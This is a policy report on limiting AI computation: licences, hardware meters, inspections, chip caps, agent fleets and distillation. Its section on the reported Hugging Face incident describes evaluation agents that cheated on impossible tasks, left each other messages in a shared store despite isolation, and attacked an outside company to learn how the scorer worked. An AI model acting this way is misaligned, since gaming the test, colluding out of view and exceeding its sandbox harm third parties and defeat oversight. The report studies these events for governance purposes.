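| Busy all the time at 56% efficiency | 30 days | 30 days | 21 days |

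A license with an end date measures use by the chip-hours held, and one that counts clock cycles measures roughly the hours a chip is switched on. Only a license that counts operations limits gains in efficiency.

None of these meters measures busy chip-hours as a scheduler would record them, because a chip can't detect whether it is waiting for a job or has none.

### From licences to a national budget

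*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closer to a computation budget than Petrie's proposal, which was meant to switch chips on or off rather than ration them. It proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set quotas in FLOP and issue licences against them, and that chips shut down or slow severely when they use up their licensed computation.

A state that bought more chips would have to license them from the same budget, so buying them would not increase the total computation it could use.

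The length of each licence determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. A cluster of 500,000 H100s reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 5.9 days, so with 18-day licences it would finish before any licence needed renewal. With one-day licences, the regulator could stop it after about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But with short licences, a broken connection to the regulator could shut down ordinary services, so Petrie later suggested making licences valid for days.

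Owners could also carry over unused licences, saving them for a large run or to keep their chips running after their government left the agreement. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

Rented chips would need licences wherever they were located, but the meter can't identify the customer. The cloud company would have to name the customer when it applied for a licence, and the regulator would have to check the contract before deducting the computation from the renting state's budget.

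Governments would also have to agree on who signs the licences. If one government's signature were enough, any government could give its own companies unlimited hours. If every government had to sign, any of them could shut down another country's data centres by refusing. Requiring a majority would reduce both risks, though a majority could still act against a minority.

### Stronger hardware

Firmware alone offers limited protection. Someone with physical access to a chip and the right equipment might defeat the checks, although Petrie thought this would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could forge licences for every chip.

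Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit would control an essential function and have its own allowance. The allowance would start at zero when the chip was switched on and fall by one with each operation the circuit authorised. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Ten thousand of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Their counts would not be FLOP totals, because one circuit might control additions and another the routing of data.

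*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes a more ambitious design, in which each AI chip is sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors its computations. The second processor would attach to each intermediate result a signed record of the FLOP used. Adding up these records would give the total for a model, even if thousands of chips had worked on it. The processors could then enforce a per-run limit by blocking any operation that would exceed it, or require a licence only for very large runs.

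Researchers have built a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail, but they have not built the full system. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chips with built-in hardware would displace unmonitored chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Changing the chip designs would take one to four years, and older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become uncompetitive. For the second period, they assume that the world's stock of chips keeps growing fast. An agreement that slowed this growth would keep unmonitored chips useful for longer.

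Equipment added to existing chips could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that developers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

### Evidence from outside the chip

Until chips have trustworthy meters, inspectors would need other evidence of use.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness | What inspectors learn |
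|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's logs | Who used which chips and when | The operator can alter or omit entries | Customers and schedules |
| Electricity | Roughly how many chips were working | It doesn't identify the job or the user | How busy the site is |
| Network traffic | Whether chips worked together | It gives little information about each chip's work | How a developer divides up a job |
| Inspectors on site | Which chips are present and how they are connected | Nobody can see a computation by looking at a chip | The site's layout and equipment |
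| Rerunning declared jobs | Whether a declared job was genuine | It doesn't reveal undeclared jobs | Code, data and possibly the model |

Some processors can make logs harder to fake by running software in a protected area and signing a record of what they loaded. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are using this method to develop training records. The method can show that a developer ran the declared software, but it can't stop the developer from running something else.

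Rerunning a job is a stronger check. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 equal segments and saves the model after each one. If 50 of the segments are false and inspectors rerun 60 chosen at random, they have about a 96% chance of picking at least one false segment, and the reruns add 6% to the computation. Each side would have to trust that the computers used for the rerun would not leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

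They are more optimistic about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send answers to users but too slow to exchange the updates that large training runs need. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Limiting connections would help enforce a per-run limit but would not measure total use, since inference could keep the chips busy all year.

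Most existing proposals rely on simpler methods. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven use on-site inspectors, seven keep a register of chip locations, and five include reports of computation used. Only three include firmware licences, and three include reruns.

### Checking use against the electricity meter

Suppose a site has 50,000 H100s and its meter records 24,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip, which also has to cover the chip's share of the servers, network and cooling. At that rate, the electricity was enough for 24 million busy H100-hours, two-thirds of the 36 million the site could have provided.

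One kilowatt is a typical value, but an upper bound has to use the lowest plausible value. If the true figure could be 30% higher or lower, the electricity was enough for between 18.5 million and 34.3 million H100-hours. The safe upper bound is therefore 34.3 million, 43% above the central estimate. Inspectors could narrow the range by measuring the site's power use during test jobs, although different jobs draw different amounts of power.

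Chips that are on but idle use electricity too. If each chip draws 0.3 kilowatts when idle and another 0.7 when busy, keeping all 50,000 on for the month takes 10,800 megawatt-hours, and the remaining 13,200 megawatt-hours would cover 18.9 million chip-hours of work. But inspectors can subtract the idle power only if they know the chips stayed on. The owner might have switched the idle ones off and used all the electricity for work.

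Converting the result to FLOP adds a larger error. The central estimate is 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% efficiency. Combining the range for power with the 18% to 56% efficiency of the Beam and *Deep Ignorance* runs gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost a sixfold range.

The check also depends on knowing which chips are in the building. If the owner secretly replaced the H100s with chips that needed half as much electricity for the same peak computation, the upper bound would double. Inspectors would have to meter any generators on the site as well. They would need hourly readings to detect a burst, because the same monthly total could come from all 50,000 chips running at full power for 20 days and then switching off.

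### Proving that chips were idle

A company that shows it ran a permitted job may also have run forbidden ones. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator shows how it used so many of its chip-hours that too few remain for a violation.

The site above has 36 million H100-hours available in the month. Any idle time that its operator can't prove counts as possible secret use. If the operator can account for 33 million hours through verified jobs and proven idle time, the other 3 million could still provide 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% efficiency, enough for four training runs above the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft would ban training. To rule out even one such run, the operator would have to account for 98% of the hours.

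The electricity meter is most useful here. If the site used only 360 megawatt-hours in the month, even at 0.7 kilowatts per chip its chips were busy for no more than 514,000 H100-hours. At 40% efficiency, that is 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the ban's threshold, and a 43% error matters much less when the total is this small.

The processor in Petrie and colleagues' sealed case could also certify that its chip had been idle or offline. With licensed chips, a government could instead show that it had issued no licence for a chip, although they consider this harder to prove than that it had issued one. For chips with neither feature, Koopmanschap and Barten propose, as a fallback, cutting the power and continuing to check that it stays off. They judge that inspection, monitoring and, as a last resort, shutting down whole sites would be technically enough to control known chips, setting aside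 whether governments would accept such measures.

### Why chips are easier to count

An inspector who arrives a month late can still count the chips. Each chip has an identity number, and cameras can show whether it leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start this kind of inspection immediately, while most of the other methods they examine need years of research. However, the computation the chips did during that month leaves no physical trace apart from records that the operator controls.

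Counting chips is not perfect either. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. But a computation budget would also miss chips without a known owner, since nobody could meter them.

A stronger objection is that a count of chips doesn't measure rented use. Inspectors in Malaysia could count the chips that Chinese companies rent there, but they couldn't tell from the hardware who was using them.

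Rental contracts could fill most of this gap. A contract and a chip count would be enough to deduct the reserved hours from China's budget, without anyone examining the company's jobs. A budget of chip-hours held could therefore cover rentals too, as long as inspectors see the real contracts and can trace the companies behind them.

### What monitoring exposes

Petrie and colleagues warn that inspections intrusive enough to verify AI development might reveal military secrets or speed up the transfer of technology between rivals, making the AI race worse. Companies also worry that detailed monitoring could expose their methods and information about their customers.

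Petrie and colleagues propose that the processors check the details and disclose only the conclusion, for instance that a model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP. This works only for rules that engineers can state precisely. A processor can compare a total with a limit, but it can't determine whether a model is safe. For questions like that, they suggest that a foreign inspector study the records in a controlled room and leave with only what he or she can remember.

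The monitored state also has to trust the equipment, because a hidden flaw could let a rival spy on its data centres or switch them off. Petrie and Aarne would publish the monitoring processor's design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using processors from several manufacturers and checking that their results match. Chip companies keep their designs secret, which is one reason to put the monitoring in a separate, simpler processor.

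### Laws and products in 2026

US lawmakers have focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill, but Congress had yet to pass the package. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page supporting the act, quotes a clause saying that the act does not require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch". A meter that stopped the chip would be such a mechanism. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version also orders a study of further measures, including ways to verify what chips are computing, which the Commerce Department could later require.

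Nvidia has begun to require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the software verifies the identity and location of chips and covers more than 100,000 of them. That would help count chips, but it doesn't limit their use.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Foster wants to disable smuggled chips, which location tracking can't do. Infobae does not mention any limit on how much a licensed chip could compute.

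## Fleets of AI agents under each kind of cap

A developer that has finished training a model can run many copies of it at once as agents, programs that carry out a task step by step with little supervision. Two cases from 2026 show how large these fleets have become. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In September, Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its main internal platform (The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*).

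Neither fleet needed a new training run, so a per-run limit would not have restricted the size of either. An installed-chip cap limits how many agents can run at once on the capped chips. A computation budget limits the total agent-hours in a period but lets the owner use them all by running many agents at once for a short time.

### How many agents a chip can run

To convert either limit into a number of agents, drafters need to know how many agents one H100 can run. ChinaTalk's April estimate of Chinese workloads assumed that an H100 handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, one H100 can run four agents if each writes 200,000 tokens an hour, or about 56 a second.

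The rate of 200,000 tokens an hour per agent is an assumption, but it seems reasonable given Anthropic's figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If the 30,000 agents made all of them, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour and, at the assumed rate, could have written about 4,400 tokens for each one.

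A published cost suggests far fewer agents per chip. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine agents that worked for a combined 800 hours on roughly $18,000 of computing, or about $22.50 per agent-hour. At an illustrative $2 per H100-hour, that would rent about 11 H100s per agent. The price may include a supplier's profit or the chips that ran the agents' experiments, and larger models produce fewer tokens per chip. The table uses this estimate and the earlier one as a range.

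| | Four agents per H100 | 11.25 H100s per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once under a cap of 50,000 H100s | 200,000 | 4,400 |
| Agent-hours from those chips in a year | 1.75 billion | 39 million |
| Agents running at once if the owner spends the same annual budget in 30 days | 2.4 million | 54,000 |
| H100s needed for 700 agents | 175 | 7,900 |
| H100s needed for 30,000 agents | 7,500 | 337,500 |

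Using the whole budget in 30 days would take about 608,000 H100s, enough to run 12 times as many agents as the cap allows. Such a surge is most useful for work that divides easily and has to finish quickly. For instance, attackers could search thousands of programs for flaws and exploit any they found before the owners could fix them. A rate ceiling would prevent such a surge.

The unit of the budget also matters more for agents than for training. A model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3, needs about 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate a token. An H100 generating 0.8 million tokens an hour would do only 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in that hour, less than 5% of its peak, because it spends much of its time moving data from memory.

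If drafters convert the 50,000-chip cap into operations at the 40% efficiency typical of training, the budget would be 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. That would cover about 15 billion agent-hours, more than eight times what 50,000 H100s can supply, so the state could buy hundreds of thousands more chips for its agents without exceeding its budget. The true gap is smaller, because agents also read a lot of text, and reading uses more of the chip's arithmetic capacity. A budget in chip-hours avoids the problem.

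Counting other chips as fractions of an H100 by peak rate could still undercount agents. Nvidia's H20 would count as 0.15 of an H100, so 333,000 H20s would fit under the same cap. If each H20 could run four agents, the fleet would grow from 200,000 agents to 1.3 million. A cap meant to limit agents should therefore also count memory bandwidth.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. From 7 July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, many of which ran for several days. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that received them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they discovered they could leave messages in a software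 store they all used.

One agent set up the main message board on the evening of 8 July. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, within four hours the agents had found a way to work out the hidden data for any task. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the data. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hundreds of agents joined on 11 July. Most stopped at about 01:30 the next morning, probably because an outside process shut them down.

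OpenAI removed some quantities from the investigators' account, so outsiders can estimate the computation only roughly. Based on the table, the 700 attackers needed between 175 and 7,900 H100s, far below a cap of 50,000. If all 1,200 agents on the message board had run nonstop for five days, they would have used at most 1.6 million H100-hours, less than 0.4% of the equivalent annual budget, so neither limit would have stopped the attack. At four agents per H100, a company could run about 3,000 agents on the 758 H100s that the 2026 US rule lets Chinese companies rent without a licence.

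A per-run limit would not have applied either, because OpenAI was testing the models, not training them. The main one was an internal model that *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol itself accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. However, according to OpenAI, agents had already left each other messages during training runs in May. MIRI's draft treaty would count those agents' computation, because it contributed to training, but not the computation of the agents in the July test.

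A cap might have made the attack less likely by limiting the test. Running 20,000 agents at once would take between 5,000 and 225,000 H100s. At the upper end, a company with 50,000 chips would have had to run the test in batches, so fewer agents could have worked together.

But agents that run at different times can also cooperate. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger computing allowance, which then organised hundreds of others. Agents in later batches could have inherited earlier work in the same way unless OpenAI wiped the store between batches. OpenAI had wiped it on 6 July, after an earlier break-in, but the agents set up new message boards within days.

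Wijk and colleagues believe that in many cases the group achieved things that a single agent could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This supports limiting how many agents run at once, but the limit would have to be very low. Six hours after the first message, only 76 agents had posted on the board, and they already had the general method of cheating. At four agents per H100, 76 agents need 19 chips, only three more than the 16 that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

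The largest models would not fit on so few chips. Even at four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes of memory, more than MIRI's draft allows an unmonitored cluster to have.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents without any limit on computation. A security tool had flagged the agents' earlier activity on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The company didn't detect the July activity until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked out the last agents.

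### Computation spent on monitoring

Better monitoring would also use computation. Anthropic checks every action by its agents before they carry it out, and in August it blocked more than 21,000 actions, about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review, and about 50 cases reach a person. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to read much of the evidence from the Hugging Face attack. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They estimate that their investigation used about $400,000 in credits for running models.

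If a budget counts monitoring, a developer close to its limit has a reason to monitor less. If the budget exempts monitoring, the developer has a reason to label other work as monitoring, since a model that reads transcripts runs on the same chips as one that writes code.

Anthropic's figures show how much depends on these labels. The company said about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. It called the figure conservative because it had classified work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. A developer seeking an exemption would probably classify such work as safety work. The parties could avoid this dispute by counting all chip-hours and setting the budget slightly higher to leave room for monitoring.

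### Agents that do AI research

Anthropic's research agents raise a different concern, that they could help the company build more capable models faster than anyone can check them. By August, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. In the work it leads, Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

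These skills improved quickly on one test, CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But experts at a July 2025 workshop still disagreed about whether AI research would become highly automated, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. Some saw these systems as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

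Running 30,000 agents all year takes 66 million H100-hours, or 15% of the annual budget, if each H100 runs four agents. If each agent needs 11.25 H100s, it takes nearly seven times the annual budget. Research agents also need chips for their experiments, so a fleet can use a lot of computation even if the agents' own reasoning takes little.

Little is known about how laboratories divide their computation. Epoch AI estimates that over three-quarters of the research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai goes to experiments and other work besides final training runs. Anthropic released figures in September that separate safety from other research, but the press accounts don't separate experiments from final runs.

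Research also competes with paying customers for chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says in a May 2026 summary that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. Under an installed-chip cap or a budget, a developer could speed up its research by serving fewer customers.

A per-run limit does not restrict most of this research, so MIRI's draft also restricts research on algorithms. A developer that gave up one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP could instead run 10,000 experiments of 10²² FLOP each.

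### Whether computation limits research progress

A budget would slow automated research only if extra agents can't make up for a shortage of chips. The best public evidence on this question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

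METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models.

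Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR credits AI with too much of the acceleration. As AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Accounting for that extra computation reduces AI's share to less than half. This is compatible with METR's finding about training computation, because a company can run many more experiments without speeding up the growth in computation used to train its final models.

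Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

Software progress here means better algorithms and methods, and labour can come from people or AI. The table shows the formula's results for several combinations.

| Research labour | Research computation | Pace of software progress |
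|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Half | 0.73 times |
| 10 times | Unchanged | 3.5 times |
| 10 times | Half | 2.6 times |
| 10 times | One-seventeenth | About the same as before |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

If the formula is right and AI labour keeps growing, freezing research computation would slow progress considerably but would not hold it to today's pace. The parties would have to cut research computation by 94% to offset a tenfold increase in AI labour.

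The table assumes that labour uses no computation, but AI agents run on chips too. If agents did all the research, they and their experiments would share one budget. Under the formula, the developer would make the most progress by using 55% of the budget to run agents and 45% for experiments. Halving the budget would then halve both uses and cut progress by 50%, compared with a 27% cut when people do the research. A budget covering both uses would therefore limit progress more as research became more automated.

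This result assumes that the number of agents per H100 and the computation needed for each experiment stay the same, but better software could improve both. If a year's research doubled what each chip-hour could do, that gain would cancel a halving of the budget. Tadepalli considers his result a reason to favour rules that restrict research computation, and he says it doesn't depend on this particular formula.

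Researchers also disagree about how much faster labour must become to double overall progress. Anthropic thinks this would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about 40 times normal productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that about five times would be enough, if productivity means how fast people work. If Anthropic's figure is right, something other than labour holds research back, and a limit on experiments could be very effective. Faster labour can achieve much more with the same chips if five times is enough.

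METR's survey evidence could support either view. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. Under Tadepalli's formula, 12 times the labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast, twice the acceleration METR measured. The employees may have overestimated their gains, or only some staff may have worked this way, and for only part of the year. A shortage of chips may also hold research back more than the formula implies.

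METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. That is a fair concern, but governments setting a research budget would need inspectors to see the redacted evidence.

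### Longer reasoning at run time

Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, checks them and tries other approaches before it answers. It can solve problems that it would get wrong if it answered immediately, but the extra reasoning takes more computation each time someone uses the model.

For a model with 104 billion active parameters, a 500-token answer takes about 1.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model writes 50,000 tokens before it finishes, the same request takes 100 times as much. About 1.8 billion of these longer requests would use as much computation as the illustrative 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP pretraining run for Kimi K3.

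OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's published data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

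The data are inconclusive. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured perplexity explains the shape of the graph, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Pretraining also began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so developers have not simply replaced training computation with reasoning.

The main difficulty with a per-run limit is that it counts the training that teaches a model to reason but not the reasoning that users later pay for. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can achieve very different results if one user pays for 1,000 tokens per problem and another pays for a million. A regulator that set the limit by testing models on short answers could therefore set it too high.

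An installed-chip cap and a budget both count this computation, but under either one the owner can concentrate it on a few problems. At 0.8 million tokens per H100-hour, 438 million H100-hours would provide about 350 trillion tokens. The state could use a million tokens on each of 350 million requests, or a trillion on each of 350 hard problems. How much the extra reasoning would help depends on the problem, and at some point more tokens may add little.

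For the same reason, a safety test means little unless the tester states how much computation the model could use. A model that fails to find a software flaw with a million tokens might succeed with a billion, or as part of a group of agents that share what they learn. At the assumed rate, a billion tokens would take only 1,250 H100-hours, so testers could try the larger amount on the most dangerous tasks before approving a model.

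## Dangerous abilities that need little computation

Running thousands of agents takes a lot of chip time, which inspectors can count, but some other routes to dangerous abilities need so little computation that no plausible cap or budget would prevent them. A developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, modify a model that someone else has published, or train a specialised model on biological data. Each year, better algorithms reduce the computation these methods need.

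### Copying a stronger model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes it as a cheap way to pass on a large model's abilities with little loss. Many developers openly distil their own models. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its best image generator into smaller models (CNAS, 2026). The practice is disputed when a company distils a competitor's model without permission.

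Training the student takes less computation because the teacher's developer has already done the trial and error. American companies now use more than half their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The student can train directly on the solutions this process found. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

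If the student had 7 billion parameters and each example was 5,000 tokens long, training would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 118 H100-hours at 40% efficiency. One server with eight H100s could finish it in 15 hours. MIRI's draft treaty requires approval only for runs at least about 60 times as large.

The teacher would use far more computation than the student. At 0.8 million tokens per H100-hour, writing the examples would take 5,000 H100-hours. If the student's developer bought the answers over the internet, those hours would normally count against the budget of the company running the teacher, or of that company's state. Drafters could count them against the budget of the customer's state instead, but this would make little difference. The non-profit 80,000 Hours reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. If each message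 took 5,000 tokens to answer, the answers would have taken about 944,000 H100-hours, or 0.2% of an annual budget of 438 million H100-hours.

A very low per-run limit could catch distillation on that scale if the student model were large. Training a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters on all those answers would take 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than MIRI's draft would allow for post-training. A student with 7 billion parameters would need only 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, below that limit.

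### How much of the American lead it recovers

The most specific estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, as reported in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* The institute found that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how abilities have risen with computation in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated, based partly on DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation lets the Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months of that lead.

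80,000 Hours compares the 6.5-month gain from distilling foreign models to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. A 16-fold increase, worth about 13 months, is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months and two are worth 6.5. If the estimate is right, a state that distils foreign models could get as far with 438 million H100-hours as it otherwise would with 1.75 billion.

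The remaining 6.5 months is close to the observed lag. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This similarity doesn't confirm distillation's share, because other kinds of imitation could explain the same gain. ChinaTalk points out that a company a few months behind can also buy training data more cheaply and use methods that others have already tested. It therefore suspects that following the Americans is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months in total. It also acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce.

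Saif Khan, quoted in an *Economist* article carried by Hindustan Times, similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan also writes for the Institute for Progress, so his estimate may not be independent.

Others think distillation gets too much credit. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees that a stronger model's outputs are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Chinese developers have published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the campaigns that Anthropic described in early 2026 had a very mixed effect. These objections are compatible with a gain of 6.5 months, since Chinese companies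 could have made most of their progress themselves and still gained that much by copying.

Moonshot denies having improved Kimi K3 this way and credits changes to the model's architecture, Lin reports. Several other leading Chinese developers also dispute the American account, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In July, Chinese officials defended distillation to American officials as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no firm commitments, according to a US official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

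There is good evidence that Chinese developers use the outputs of American models, but not good evidence of how much they gain from them. The Straits Times published a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe researchers using American models to write answers and code for training. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* cites a Chinese study in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude. This is weaker evidence, because a model can also learn to say that from text on the internet.

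American companies are now making their models harder to copy. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are collecting outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data collected by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign accounts. In programming, a customer can see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, even when its reasoning is hidden.

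Distillation doesn't replace large training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin's publication that blocking distillation would mainly delay updates between major models, whereas limits on computing power would affect the pretraining of the major models. A computation budget would therefore still restrict a developer building a large new model, even if the developer used distillation to give the model some of its abilities.

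### Modifying published models

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them. A user can fine-tune a model on a small amount of material to teach it a new skill or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning a model with 104 billion active parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 438 H100-hours, which is a millionth of the annual budget of 50,000 H100s.

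The largest models need too much memory for a small cluster, but smaller ones fit. A user may also be able to distil a large published model into a small one. CNAS points out that once one developer has extracted a stronger model's abilities, others can distil them from that developer's model. For example, blocking access to Claude would not stop anyone from copying a published model that had already been distilled from it.

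Published models are several months behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights secret. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for leading Chinese models, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*. A joint US and UK government assessment concluded that Kimi K3 was probably closer to six months behind on cyber abilities, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Tom's Hardware suggests that restrictions on chips and distillation could widen the overall gap to nine months.

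A published model can come closer on a particular skill. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, while Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that nobody has independently verified the results and that CyberGym is only one measure of cyber ability.

If a dangerous ability reaches published models six months after it appears in a closed one, defenders have about six months to prepare. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress note in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that early access lets companies find and fix flaws in their software before attackers can exploit them. They think this kind of preparation is much harder in biology. Once the weights are published, a budget can limit how many copies people run, but it can't withdraw the model.

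### Biological models

A biological model trains on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use such models to design new molecules, including medicines, and the same models could help someone design harmful molecules. A useful model can be small because it doesn't have to learn languages, programming and the many other subjects a chatbot covers.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, compared with 10²⁶ for other models. At 40% efficiency, a state with an annual budget of 438 million H100-hours could carry out more than 6,000 runs of 10²³ operations each year.

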